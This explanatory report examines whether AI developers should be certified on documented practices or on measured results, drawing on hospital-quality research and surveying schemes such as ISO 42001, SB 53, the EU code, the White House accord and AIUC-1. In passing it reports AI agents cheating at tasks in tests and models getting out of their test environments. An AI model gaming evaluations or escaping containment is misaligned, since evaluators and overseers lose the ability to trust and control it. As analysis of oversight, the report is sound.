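# Certifying AI developers by documented practice or by measured results

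## What a certificate for an AI developer can rest on

Certification is a formal statement by a body that a product, a person or an organisation meets a stated standard. Winfield and Studley (2023), in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, use the International Organization for Standardization's definition, which adds that the body should be independent and the assurance written. Factories are certified for quality management, and toasters for fire safety. Certification of AI developers, meaning the companies that train AI models and sell or release them, is new, and there is no agreement yet on what a certificate should be based on.

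A certifier can use roughly two kinds of evidence. It can check how a developer works, by looking at its policies, audits, disclosures and association memberships, or it can measure how the developer's systems behave, by running tests and counting incidents. Checks on practice give an answer quickly, but they may predict little, and a developer can comply just for appearance. Measured results bear directly on quality but need many cases to be informative. Hospitals, environmental programmes and makers of safety-critical software have faced the same choice for decades, so much of the best evidence on this choice comes from outside AI, and applying it to AI always requires judgement.

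### What outsiders cannot see

There is demand for certificates because developers know far more about their systems than the people who buy, insure or regulate them. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of hidden facts. Outsiders can detect a "credence attribute", such as whether a system treats different groups of people fairly, only as a trend over repeated observations. They cannot detect a "Potemkin attribute", such as how thoroughly the developer tested the system before release, however long they watch. A certifying body can help with the first by pooling observations that no single customer has, and with the second by sending an assessor (the outside party that checks practice or runs tests) to look inside the company.

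Without that help, buyers face what economists call adverse selection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how careful developers pay for safety while less careful ones make similar claims for less money, so the market ends up rewarding claims rather than safety. The paper advocates outside auditing, and several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, but that doesn't affect whether this argument is sound.

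Insurers have responded by cutting back their cover for AI. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies, and reports that US state commissioners have approved over 80 percent of requests to remove AI from existing ones. A lawyer interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes insurers as "moving very quickly to limit this exposure". Allen attributes the retreat partly to the fact that underwriters cannot verify how a customer uses AI, while the customers with the riskiest uses are the keenest to buy cover. A developer's certificate would only partly fix this, because much of what insurers can't see happens at the company using the model. Nor would any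 certificate remove another obstacle Allen names, which is that one defect in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once.

Governments are interested too. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet the safety of AI models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Britain already had the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers many American bills, executive actions and industry plans. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) states the complaint behind these proposals, that safety claims about AI "still rely entirely" on evaluations that companies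 produce or on assessors they select. "Entirely" is a bit strong. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan put its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* online, a public record of its own tests on AI models. But a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), notes that most public safety data still comes from the developers' own evaluations.

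### Structure, process and outcome

The usual way of sorting evidence about quality comes from medicine. Donabedian (2005) divided this evidence into structure, process and outcome in *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, first published in 1966. Ayanian and Markel (2016) found that the division still guided efforts to improve care fifty years later.

Structure is the setting in which the work happens, including the staff's qualifications, the equipment and how the institution is organised. An AI equivalent would be a safety team with the power to stop a release. Process is the work itself. In a hospital, that includes whether the physician ordered suitable tests and had grounds for the treatment. At an AI developer, it includes whether the safety team ran the tests required by company policy before the last release went out. Outcome is the result, such as whether patients recover, or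 whether AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, do a task honestly or cheat at it. Gray Swan found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios.

(The last example is not quite the end of the line. Donabedian pointed out that means and ends form a chain, with intermediate ends along the way, and an agent that cheats in a test has not yet harmed a customer.)

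Structure and process describe how a developer works, and a certifier uses them as stand-ins for a quality it can't see directly. The term "process proxy" covers both. "Measured performance" refers to outcomes, meaning what a developer's systems do in tests or in use, and a "track record" is one developer's measured performance accumulated over time. Each "observation" in that record is one independent case in which a failure could have occurred and somebody looked for it.

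Donabedian called outcomes "the ultimate validators" of quality but gave many reasons to be careful with them. Things other than medical care affect them, they can take years or decades to appear, and a bad death rate doesn't show what the hospital is doing wrong. Structure is easy to check, but he wrote that its relationship to process and outcome was "often not well established". Process gives less stable and less final estimates than outcome does, though he thought it might better show whether people are practising medicine properly.

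McAuliffe (1979), in *Measuring the Quality of Medical Care*, went further and denied that outcomes are clearly a better measure of quality. The best treatment can fail, sometimes in most cases, and patients routinely recover despite bad treatment. So whether a patient got well does not define whether the care was good, and on logic alone the care itself should be the main thing to assess. This argument is fairly persuasive for medicine, but it carries over to AI only in part. Buyers and insurers bear the cost of failures, so they mainly want to know how many to expect, rather than whether the developer behaved properly. McAuliffe's narrower point, that outcomes reflect a lot that has nothing to do with quality, does carry over.

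### Certifying a developer, a model or a product

"Certified AI" could refer to a developer, a model or a product. *Auditing large language models* (2023) proposes governance audits for the companies that build language models, model audits for the models, and application audits for the products that other firms build on them. A hospital's appointment assistant, including its instructions, filters and access to records, is a product. Dozens of other products may use the same underlying language model. The developer is the company that trained that model, including everything else it sells or is developing.

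A finding about one of these may not hold for the others. Brundage and colleagues call it "portfolio blindness" when an auditor examines a company's most visible or best-behaved system and treats it as typical. They also warn that switching on a new tool or loosening a filter can change a product's risks while the model stays the same, so an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

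Knowing who developed a model can help a lot or only a little in predicting how often it cheats, because some developers' models differ more than others'. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs on the Gray Swan measure, but InternetUA reports that another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8% on the same measure. OpenAI's models looked much more alike when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested them on hacking tasks. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of 475 runs each, differences that could be due to chance alone.

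A developer's certificate is a forecast. A certificate for a model can rest on tests of that model, but one that covers a developer for the next year also covers whatever the company releases in that time, including models that don't exist yet and can't be tested. It assumes that something about the company carries over from one model to the next. The best argument for looking at practice is probably that companies replace models quickly, while their habits and internal rules tend to last longer. Cihon and colleagues recommend relying on governance criteria for roughly this reason. But a practice can last for years and still make no difference to how the systems behave.

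### Two ways a certificate can fail

Cihon and colleagues, drawing on research into management standards, describe two ways certification can fail. In "symbol-substance decoupling", the certificate attests to a practice that the developer doesn't really carry out, as when company policy requires a safety sign-off before every release and a manager signs without reading anything. In "means-ends decoupling", the developer carries out the practice faithfully but it doesn't achieve the goal, as when the safety team runs every required test but the tests are designed to detect the wrong failures.

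Better auditing helps against practices that exist only on paper. Cihon and colleagues recommend repeated assessments, assessors who gather their own evidence as well as reading the applicant's documents, and serious consequences for failing. These measures do little about a practice that is carried out but useless. Even if an auditor with access to every file and employee correctly confirmed that useless tests took place, the certificate would be worthless to a buyer. Someone has to compare the practice with results to find out whether it works.

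Criteria can end up useless if they are too uniform for the different circumstances they have to fit, improve one thing while making another worse, or are so rigid that they stop a company from adopting a better solution. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) raises a similar concern about current proposals, that a badly built system of assessment could miss "the most consequential mechanisms of risk". In 2021, Cihon and colleagues rated third-party certification of organisations as high on matching symbol to substance but only medium on matching means to ends. Those ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the order seems right.

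### Mean, variance, R² and reliability

Whether a practice predicts results is a statistical question, and four terms are enough to state it. Suppose there are four developers whose systems would fail, in the very long run, on 2, 4, 6 and 8 of every 1,000 tasks. (These numbers are invented.)

The mean is the ordinary average, here 5. The variance measures how much the developers differ, and is the average of their squared distances from the mean. The distances are 3, 1, 1 and 3, so the squares are 9, 1, 1 and 9, and the variance is 5. If all four developers failed equally often, the variance would be zero and there would be no point in certifying some and not others.

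Now an assessor audits the four developers' practices. The developers with failure rates of 2 and 6 per 1,000 tasks pass, and those with rates of 4 and 8 do not. The average rate is 4 among those that pass and 6 among the others, so someone who knew only the audit results would guess 4 or 6 for each developer. Each guess is 1 away from the overall mean of 5, so the guesses have a variance of 1, while the real rates have a variance of 5. R², or variance explained, is the share of the variance in the real rates that the audit predicts, which here is 1/5, or 0.2. The audit carries some information, but it passes a developer that fails on 6 tasks in 1,000 and rejects one that fails on 4.

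The reliability of measured results is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between developers. Assessors can't observe long-run failure rates, only counts from a limited number of tasks, and those counts vary by chance. A developer with a true rate of 5 failures per 1,000 tasks could easily show 3 in one batch of 1,000 and 8 in the next. If an assessor tests each of the four developers on 1,000 independent tasks, chance adds a variance of about 5 to the measured rates per 1,000 tasks, as much as the real differences add. The total variance is then about 10, half of which comes from real differences, so the reliability is 0.5. With 10,000 tasks each, the variance due to chance falls to about 0.5 and the reliability rises to about 0.91.

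A measure can be reliable without measuring the right thing. McAuliffe analyzed death rates after surgery at 34 American hospitals and calculated that the type of operation explained 68.6% of the variance between them. Adding the patients' physical condition raised this to 74.4%. Counting more deaths would have made the rates more reliable, but not a better measure of the surgeons' performance. The same thing could easily happen with AI, because a developer whose customers hand over harder tasks will show more failures. A fair comparison therefore needs the same tasks or some correction for difficulty.

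### Two developers

The awkward case for a certifier is the one where practice and results disagree. Take two developers, both invented.

Developer A passes an audit of its practices. It has a written policy for releasing models, a safety lead who doesn't report to sales, and records showing that staff followed the policy. It is also new, with almost no record of how its systems behave. Developer B fails the same audit. It discloses little, has no written release policy, and can't show who approved what. But B has been releasing models for years, and outside assessors have tested them on many tasks and found few failures.

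Suppose developer A has the better audit and developer B has the better record of results. The certifier must judge whose systems are likely to fail less often from now on, given the same tasks. Someone who trusts audits will pick A, since B may have been lucky so far or may have earned its record with models it no longer sells, while someone who trusts records will pick B and question whether A's documented practices have been shown to prevent failures. Either could be right, depending on how much of the real difference between developers the audit predicts, how many independent observations B's record contains, and how closely B's next model will resemble the models in that record.

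## What existing schemes for AI developers check

Most of the schemes that apply to AI developers in December 2026 check whether a company has policies, follows them and publishes them. An assessor using these schemes could learn a lot about developer A, which has documented practices, but little about developer B, which has a long record. Few of the schemes award a certificate that a company can lose. The rest are laws, codes and promises, and a developer that does badly under them may face a fine, an order from a regulator, an unfavourable report or no consequence.

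### ISO/IEC 42001

In December 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation decides how to build or use AI. To meet the standard, an organisation must write an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must state which it has adopted and why it left out the others.

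Private certification bodies issue ISO 42001 certificates, and national accreditors check those bodies. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm that does this work, the American accreditor ANAB granted its first ISO 42001 accreditation only in September 2024. The auditor first reads the developer's documents, then checks whether staff follow them. A certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit in each year between full audits. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had an ISO 42001 certificate.

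If an auditor finds a serious breach of the standard and the company doesn't fix it, the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate. The standard requires a company to decide what to measure and to act on what it finds, but it sets no maximum failure rate, so bad results alone are not a breach. For example, a developer that aims for no more than 1 failure in 100 tasks but measures 3 can keep its certificate if it records the shortfall and draws up a plan to correct it. A developer that keeps no records can't get a certificate, even if its systems fail only once in 1,000 tasks.

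The applicant also chooses which parts of its business the management system covers. A buyer therefore has to read the scope printed on the certificate, since it may leave out the product the buyer cares about.

### California's SB 53 and the laws modelled on it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those that also had over $500 million in revenue the year before. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. They must review the framework at least once a year and, when they release a new frontier model, publish a report summarizing their risk assessments and any part outside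 evaluators played. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, by default every three months, of the risks from using their own models inside the company.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes the reasoning behind the act. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. The government's checking seems to be the less developed part so far. The act does not require an outside audit, and most of what the state receives is documents that the companies wrote. The Carnegie report concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluation and assessment, and leaves open how detailed the frameworks should be.

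SB 53 produces some evidence about results. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers events such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, but it excludes most ordinary failures. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary of these incidents with the companies' names removed, so a certifier could not use it to build a track record for any one developer.

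California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or report what it should, makes false statements about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. Honestly reporting a bad result is not a violation. The penalty for breaking a framework also gives companies an incentive to promise little in it.

New York and Illinois now have similar frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

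### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models. Companies can voluntarily follow the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they meet those duties. The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk".

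A company that signs this chapter writes a safety framework, states in advance how much risk it will accept, and reassesses the framework at least once a year. For each covered model, it sends the Commission's AI Office a report that includes its evaluation results. It must also bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. Measured results therefore play a larger role than under SB 53, but the company still proposes the tests and decides how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

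Signing the code doesn't earn a certificate, but the duties behind it are binding, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer with a bad enough result could therefore lose the European market for that model, which is a heavier consequence than any of the American schemes carries. Whether that happened would depend on the regulator's judgement of the risk, since the law sets no failure rate that triggers a recall.

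### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" here just means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out; it is Trump's preferred name for the technology.) The six are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company commits to four "layers of controls and audits":

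1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
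3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees the arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside assessors.

Nearly all of this is process. The promise about hacking is an exception, because an outsider could in principle count how often a model breaks into a system it shouldn't. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the promise's wording to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, in which models got out of their test environments. But the accord doesn't assign anyone to count break-ins, and the outside assessor's job is to judge the controls.

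The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that the White House published after the six companies met its AI task force (SpaceX, xAI's parent company, now appears in xAI's place):

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
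- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Oddly, the companies will hire their auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards for an auditor to check. Those standards are internal, so each of the six companies may end up with different ones. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the board review is only an aim.

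The accord also leaves open who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules. The term "auditor or evaluator" also covers two different jobs. An auditor might sample release records to see whether the right people signed them, while an evaluator might spend weeks trying to make the model misbehave. The Center for Democracy and Technology groups both under third-party assessment. Either would satisfy the accord, but only the evaluator would produce evidence about results.

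A company that signs the accord and breaks its word faces no stated penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signatories and the administration announced no means of enforcing it. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that in October the administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the pledges were still voluntary in December, so it isn't clear what that warning would mean in practice.

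### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

SOC 2 is an older scheme that software companies use to reassure business customers about how they handle data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules. The company's management describes its system and asserts that its controls meet a set of criteria, and an independent accounting firm examines that assertion and gives an opinion on it. The criteria always include security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and correct data processing. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* uses the term "assertion-based examination", which fairly describes the method and its limits.

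A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year. For example, a company might state that employees who leave lose access to customer data within a day. For a Type II report, the accountants would take a sample of the people who left during the period and check when each lost access. This provides good evidence about access to data, but almost none about whether the company's AI gives correct answers or follows instructions. That may change somewhat, as KPMG expects upcoming revisions to the criteria to cover AI.

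A SOC 2 audit produces a report, though people often call it certification. The accountants can list exceptions in the report or give a qualified or adverse opinion, and customers decide how much that matters.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, comes much closer to measuring results. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in areas including security, safety, reliability and privacy. An accredited auditor reviews the controls once a year. AIUC itself runs the technical evaluations and repeats them every quarter. Schellman, the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor, says they involve thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. The AICPA and AIUC now offer the two schemes together, so a company can get a SOC 2 report on its controls and an AIUC-1 certificate that depends partly on how its agent behaves.

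Of the schemes in force, this pairing is the closest to what a certifier would want for using both kinds of evidence. An agent that passed in March but did badly in June could in principle lose its certificate because of its measured behaviour, even if the documentation had not changed. Quarterly testing also suits products that change often.

AIUC-1 has two limitations as a way to judge developers. First, it certifies a product, the agent, and the company selling the agent may have built it on a model that another company trained. A good result is then only indirect evidence about the model's developer, and even weaker evidence about the next model. Second, AIUC updates the standard every quarter to keep up with new capabilities and incidents. The updates keep the standard relevant, but if they change the tests, an agent's results may not be comparable from one quarter to the next, which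 makes it harder to build a track record from them.

### Assessors inside the laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside assessors into their companies, though no law or certificate requires it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

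OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR again, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These assessors can look at both kinds of evidence. Someone with an employee's access could read the policy for releasing models, ask staff whether they follow it, and study how the models behave before release. They are also well placed to detect when a manager signs off without reading anything. Because the assessors stay, they can notice changes that an annual audit would miss.

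Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is more accurate about access than authority, because a bank examiner works for a government agency that can order the bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only publish what it finds. Anthropic and OpenAI can't lose a certificate over the results, because no certificate exists. The accord requires an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and both companies could reasonably argue that they already have one.

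### Government testing

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for classified benchmarking of AI models. On 9 September, the administration still hadn't published the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems that supports the order. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, complains about this in its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Classified results may be useful to the government, but a private certifier can't base a public certificate on them.

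*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, sets out a plan to work with developers on technical practices that could later inform formal standards. The institute tests models but says it does not want to impose requirements, so its plan does not currently add any check that a developer could fail.

### The planned standards authority

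Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up their own standards body. The idea comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms.

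*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report in The Information that the three companies hope to launch a body with that tentative name by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Under this plan, the auditors would be certified, but the developers might not be. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

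The latest development, from October, is that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the Super Intelligence Force, may let the leading companies set up an organisation to regulate themselves on safety and security, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). That would give the plan official approval but not legal power. FINRA is effective partly because American brokers who deal with the public have to belong to it, and it can fine or expel them. The founders of the AI body have not said what enforcement powers it would have. If membership is voluntary, a developer that dislikes a finding could leave.

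Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. A body that three large companies design could easily favour practices that only large companies can afford, which is another reason to ask for evidence that those practices work.

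| Scheme | Evidence checked | Assessor | Consequence of doing badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, procedures and records | Accredited certification body, every year | Loss of the certificate for serious breaches that the company doesn't fix; bad results alone are not a breach |
| SB 53 (California) | Safety frameworks, release reports, incident reports | State bodies; no compulsory outside audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
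| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same as SB 53 | State bodies | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU code of practice | Safety frameworks and model reports, including test results | EU AI Office, normally with outside evaluators | Under the AI Act, fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, or an order to withdraw the model |
| White House accord | Internal controls | An auditor or evaluator that the company hires, and a board committee | No stated penalty |
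| SOC 2 | Controls over systems and data, on one date or over a period | Independent accounting firm | Exceptions or an adverse opinion in the report |
| AIUC-1 | Controls, and an agent's behaviour in adversarial tests | Accredited auditor every year; AIUC every quarter | In principle, loss of the agent's certificate |
| METR at Anthropic | Whatever access like an employee's reveals | METR | A published report, with narrow redactions |
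| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Matters within each assessor's agreed scope | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire | Published findings, subject to redactions and possible delay |
| US government benchmarking | Models' performance on classified tests | Federal government | No public certificate at stake |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Tests before release and incident reports | Auditors that the authority would certify | Enforcement powers still open |

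## Does good documented practice predict good results?

Most schemes in force would favour developer A, which has the good audit, over developer B, which has the good record. This preference makes sense only if companies with better practices also produce systems that fail less often. Researchers have tested this assumption in hospitals and factories for decades, and engineers have argued about it in aviation. On the whole, documented practice predicts results only weakly, even where trials have shown that the practice itself works.

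### The case for checking practice

Lilford, Brown and Nicholl (2007) argue in the BMJ article *Use of process measures to monitor the quality of clinical practice* that anyone who rewards or punishes hospitals should judge what the staff do rather than how the patients fare. Like Donabedian and McAuliffe, they see death rates as a weak signal of quality, and they cite modelling in which more than half of the hospitals with the worst care had death rates in the normal range. Adjusting for how sick the patients were doesn't solve this, because it can't account for differences that nobody recorded. Adjustment can even add bias, for example if old age raises the risk of death more among poor patients and some hospitals treat more poor patients than others.

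An organization that finds a faulty practice also knows what to fix. If a hospital finds that many patients with a broken hip wait more than a day for surgery, it can operate sooner. If it finds only that its death rate is high, the staff may spend their effort disputing the figures. Similarly, an AI developer told only that its models cause more incidents than average may dispute the finding, whereas one that skipped a test before a release can run the test.

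Practice is also easier to judge than results when harm comes late. A clinic that never checks its diabetic patients for early kidney damage may see no bad results for years. Some of the harms that AI regulators worry about most, such as biological attacks, have few or no cases to count, so practice may be most of what a certifier can check. Even for common harms, checking practice takes far fewer cases than checking death rates, as Mant and Hicks calculated for heart attacks in 1995.

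Lilford and colleagues accept a practice as a standard only if it is self-evidently good or evidence shows that it works, and only if it matters enough to justify the effort. Otherwise staff may neglect useful work to do useless work that is monitored. They also found no correlation between how well 20 British maternity units followed one evidence-based criterion and how well they followed another. If AI developers are similar, an auditor who checks some of a developer's controls will learn little about how well it follows the others.

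*Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001) sensibly suggests measuring outcomes where differences in care are likely to cause real differences in results, and where those results are common enough to count. Elsewhere, checking practice may protect people better. By this rule, a certifier would count how often AI agents cheat at tasks, and check what developers do to prevent catastrophes.

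Few practices of AI developers meet Lilford and colleagues' condition. Nobody has run a trial of keeping the safety lead independent of the sales department, for example, though it sounds wise. Lilford and colleagues say that anyone who judges hospitals by outcomes must first prove that the outcomes correlate strongly with quality, since a statistically significant link is not enough. It seems fair to ask the same of anyone who judges developers by practice.

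### Heart attacks and Dutch hospitals

*Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction* (Bradley et al., 2006) compared publicly reported measures of heart-attack care at 962 American hospitals with risk-adjusted death rates within 30 days among patients aged 66 or over. The measures included the share of patients who received aspirin or beta blockers and the time before doctors reopened the blocked artery. Some measures were significantly correlated with death rates, but all of them together explained only 6.0% of the variation between hospitals, even though trials had already shown that several of the treatments save lives.

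With an R² of 0.06, these scores are not much help in choosing a hospital. Knowing all of them would reduce the typical error in guessing a hospital's death rate by only about 3%, because the error is multiplied by the square root of 1 − 0.06, or about 0.97. The true R² may be somewhat higher, since estimated death rates contain errors that no practice could predict. If only half of the variance in those estimates reflected real differences, the scores would explain about 12% of the real differences.

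*On the correlation between outcome indicators and the structure and process indicators* (Salampessy, Portrait and colleagues, 2021) reports a broader test on Dutch hospitals, nearly all of which must publish their scores. The test covered breast cancer, colorectal cancer and hip replacement from 2011 to 2018, with about 78 hospitals in a typical year. Of 204 comparisons between a practice and an outcome, 27 were statistically significant. Better practice went with better results in 16 of those and with worse results in 11. Chance alone would produce about 10 significant comparisons. The practices with the strongest scientific support predicted results no better. Of their 106 comparisons, six significantly linked better practice to better results and six to worse results.

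Salampessy and colleagues conclude that practice indicators are unsuitable for telling the public which hospitals have better outcomes. This is a little too pessimistic. When they averaged each hospital's scores over several years, which removes some of the noise, 10 of 38 comparisons were significant. Eight of those were in the expected direction, compared with about one expected by chance. The comparisons overlap, so this isn't conclusive, but it looks more like a weak relationship than none. The yearly samples could also easily miss a weak relationship, since they had slightly less than an 80% chance of detecting a practice that explained 9% of the variation, and a lower chance of detecting one that explained 6%.

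### How a treatment can work and still predict little

A treatment can save lives in trials even though hospitals that use it more have hardly fewer deaths. *Challenges in Assessing the Process–Outcome Link in Practice* (Parast, Doyle and colleagues, 2015) explains this with beta blockers. In trials with more than 20,000 patients, giving the drug after a heart attack cut deaths by 1.2 percentage points, which is the difference between treating everybody and treating nobody. But by 2004, American hospitals at the 25th percentile already gave the drug to 87% of eligible patients, and those at the 75th gave it to 97%. With a 10-point gap in treatment, the expected gap in deaths is a tenth of 1.2 points, or 0.12 points, which hardly any study of hospitals could detect.

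A certifier can't use a practice that nearly every developer follows to tell developers apart. The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires may well make AI models safer, but a certifier learns almost nothing from finding that a particular large developer has published one. Practices are most informative when some developers follow them and others don't.

Other differences between providers can distort the comparison. Parast and colleagues simulated a study with one unrecorded factor, moderately linked both to receiving the treatment and to the outcome. The chance of finding an effect where none existed rose from 5% to as much as 13%, and the chance of detecting a real effect fell from 86% to 53%. Bad results may also lead to good practice. Salampessy and colleagues point out that a hospital with many infections may respond by following its antibiotic guidelines more strictly. An AI company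 could easily respond to an embarrassing incident in the same way, by hiring a large safety team.

None of this is a reason to give up beta blockers. Parast and colleagues reasonably say that one observational study that finds no link is unlikely to outweigh a series of randomised trials that find one. A trial shows whether a practice helps when everything else stays the same, which a certifier would want to know when deciding what to require of every developer. But to choose between two developers, the certifier needs to know whether companies that follow the practice do better overall, and they may not, even if trials show that the practice helps.

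### Accredited hospitals

Accreditation is closer to an AI developer's certificate, because inspectors look at the whole organisation. Most American hospitals pay a private body, usually the Joint Commission, to accredit them, and states inspect the rest. Lam, Figueroa and colleagues compared the two groups using the records of 4.2 million Medicare patients at 4,400 hospitals (summarised in AHRQ PSNet, *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, 2018). For 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% of patients at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, against 10.6% at the others, a difference that did not meet the researchers' preset threshold for statistical significance. For six kinds of surgery, the rate was 2.4% in both groups. Readmissions for the medical conditions were slightly lower at accredited hospitals, at 22.4% against 23.2%.

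Even the small gap in deaths may not be due to accreditation. Advisory Board (2018) quotes Ashish Jha, a co-author of the study, as saying that big, wealthy hospitals are more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation, and people expect those hospitals to do better anyway. But state inspectors visited the comparison hospitals, so the study shows only that private accreditation adds little to public inspection, not what would happen without inspections. This makes it less useful to an AI certifier, since most AI developers face no compulsory inspection.

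Pellegrini (2019) replied to the study with a count of 170 published articles, of which 135 favoured accreditation or certification and only four found against it. A count like this gives a small, weak study as much weight as one with millions of patients, and it doesn't show how large the benefits were. Pellegrini's better argument is that researchers should test accreditation on the outcomes it is designed to improve. Likewise, it would be unfair to judge an AI developer's data security certificate by how often its models give wrong answers.

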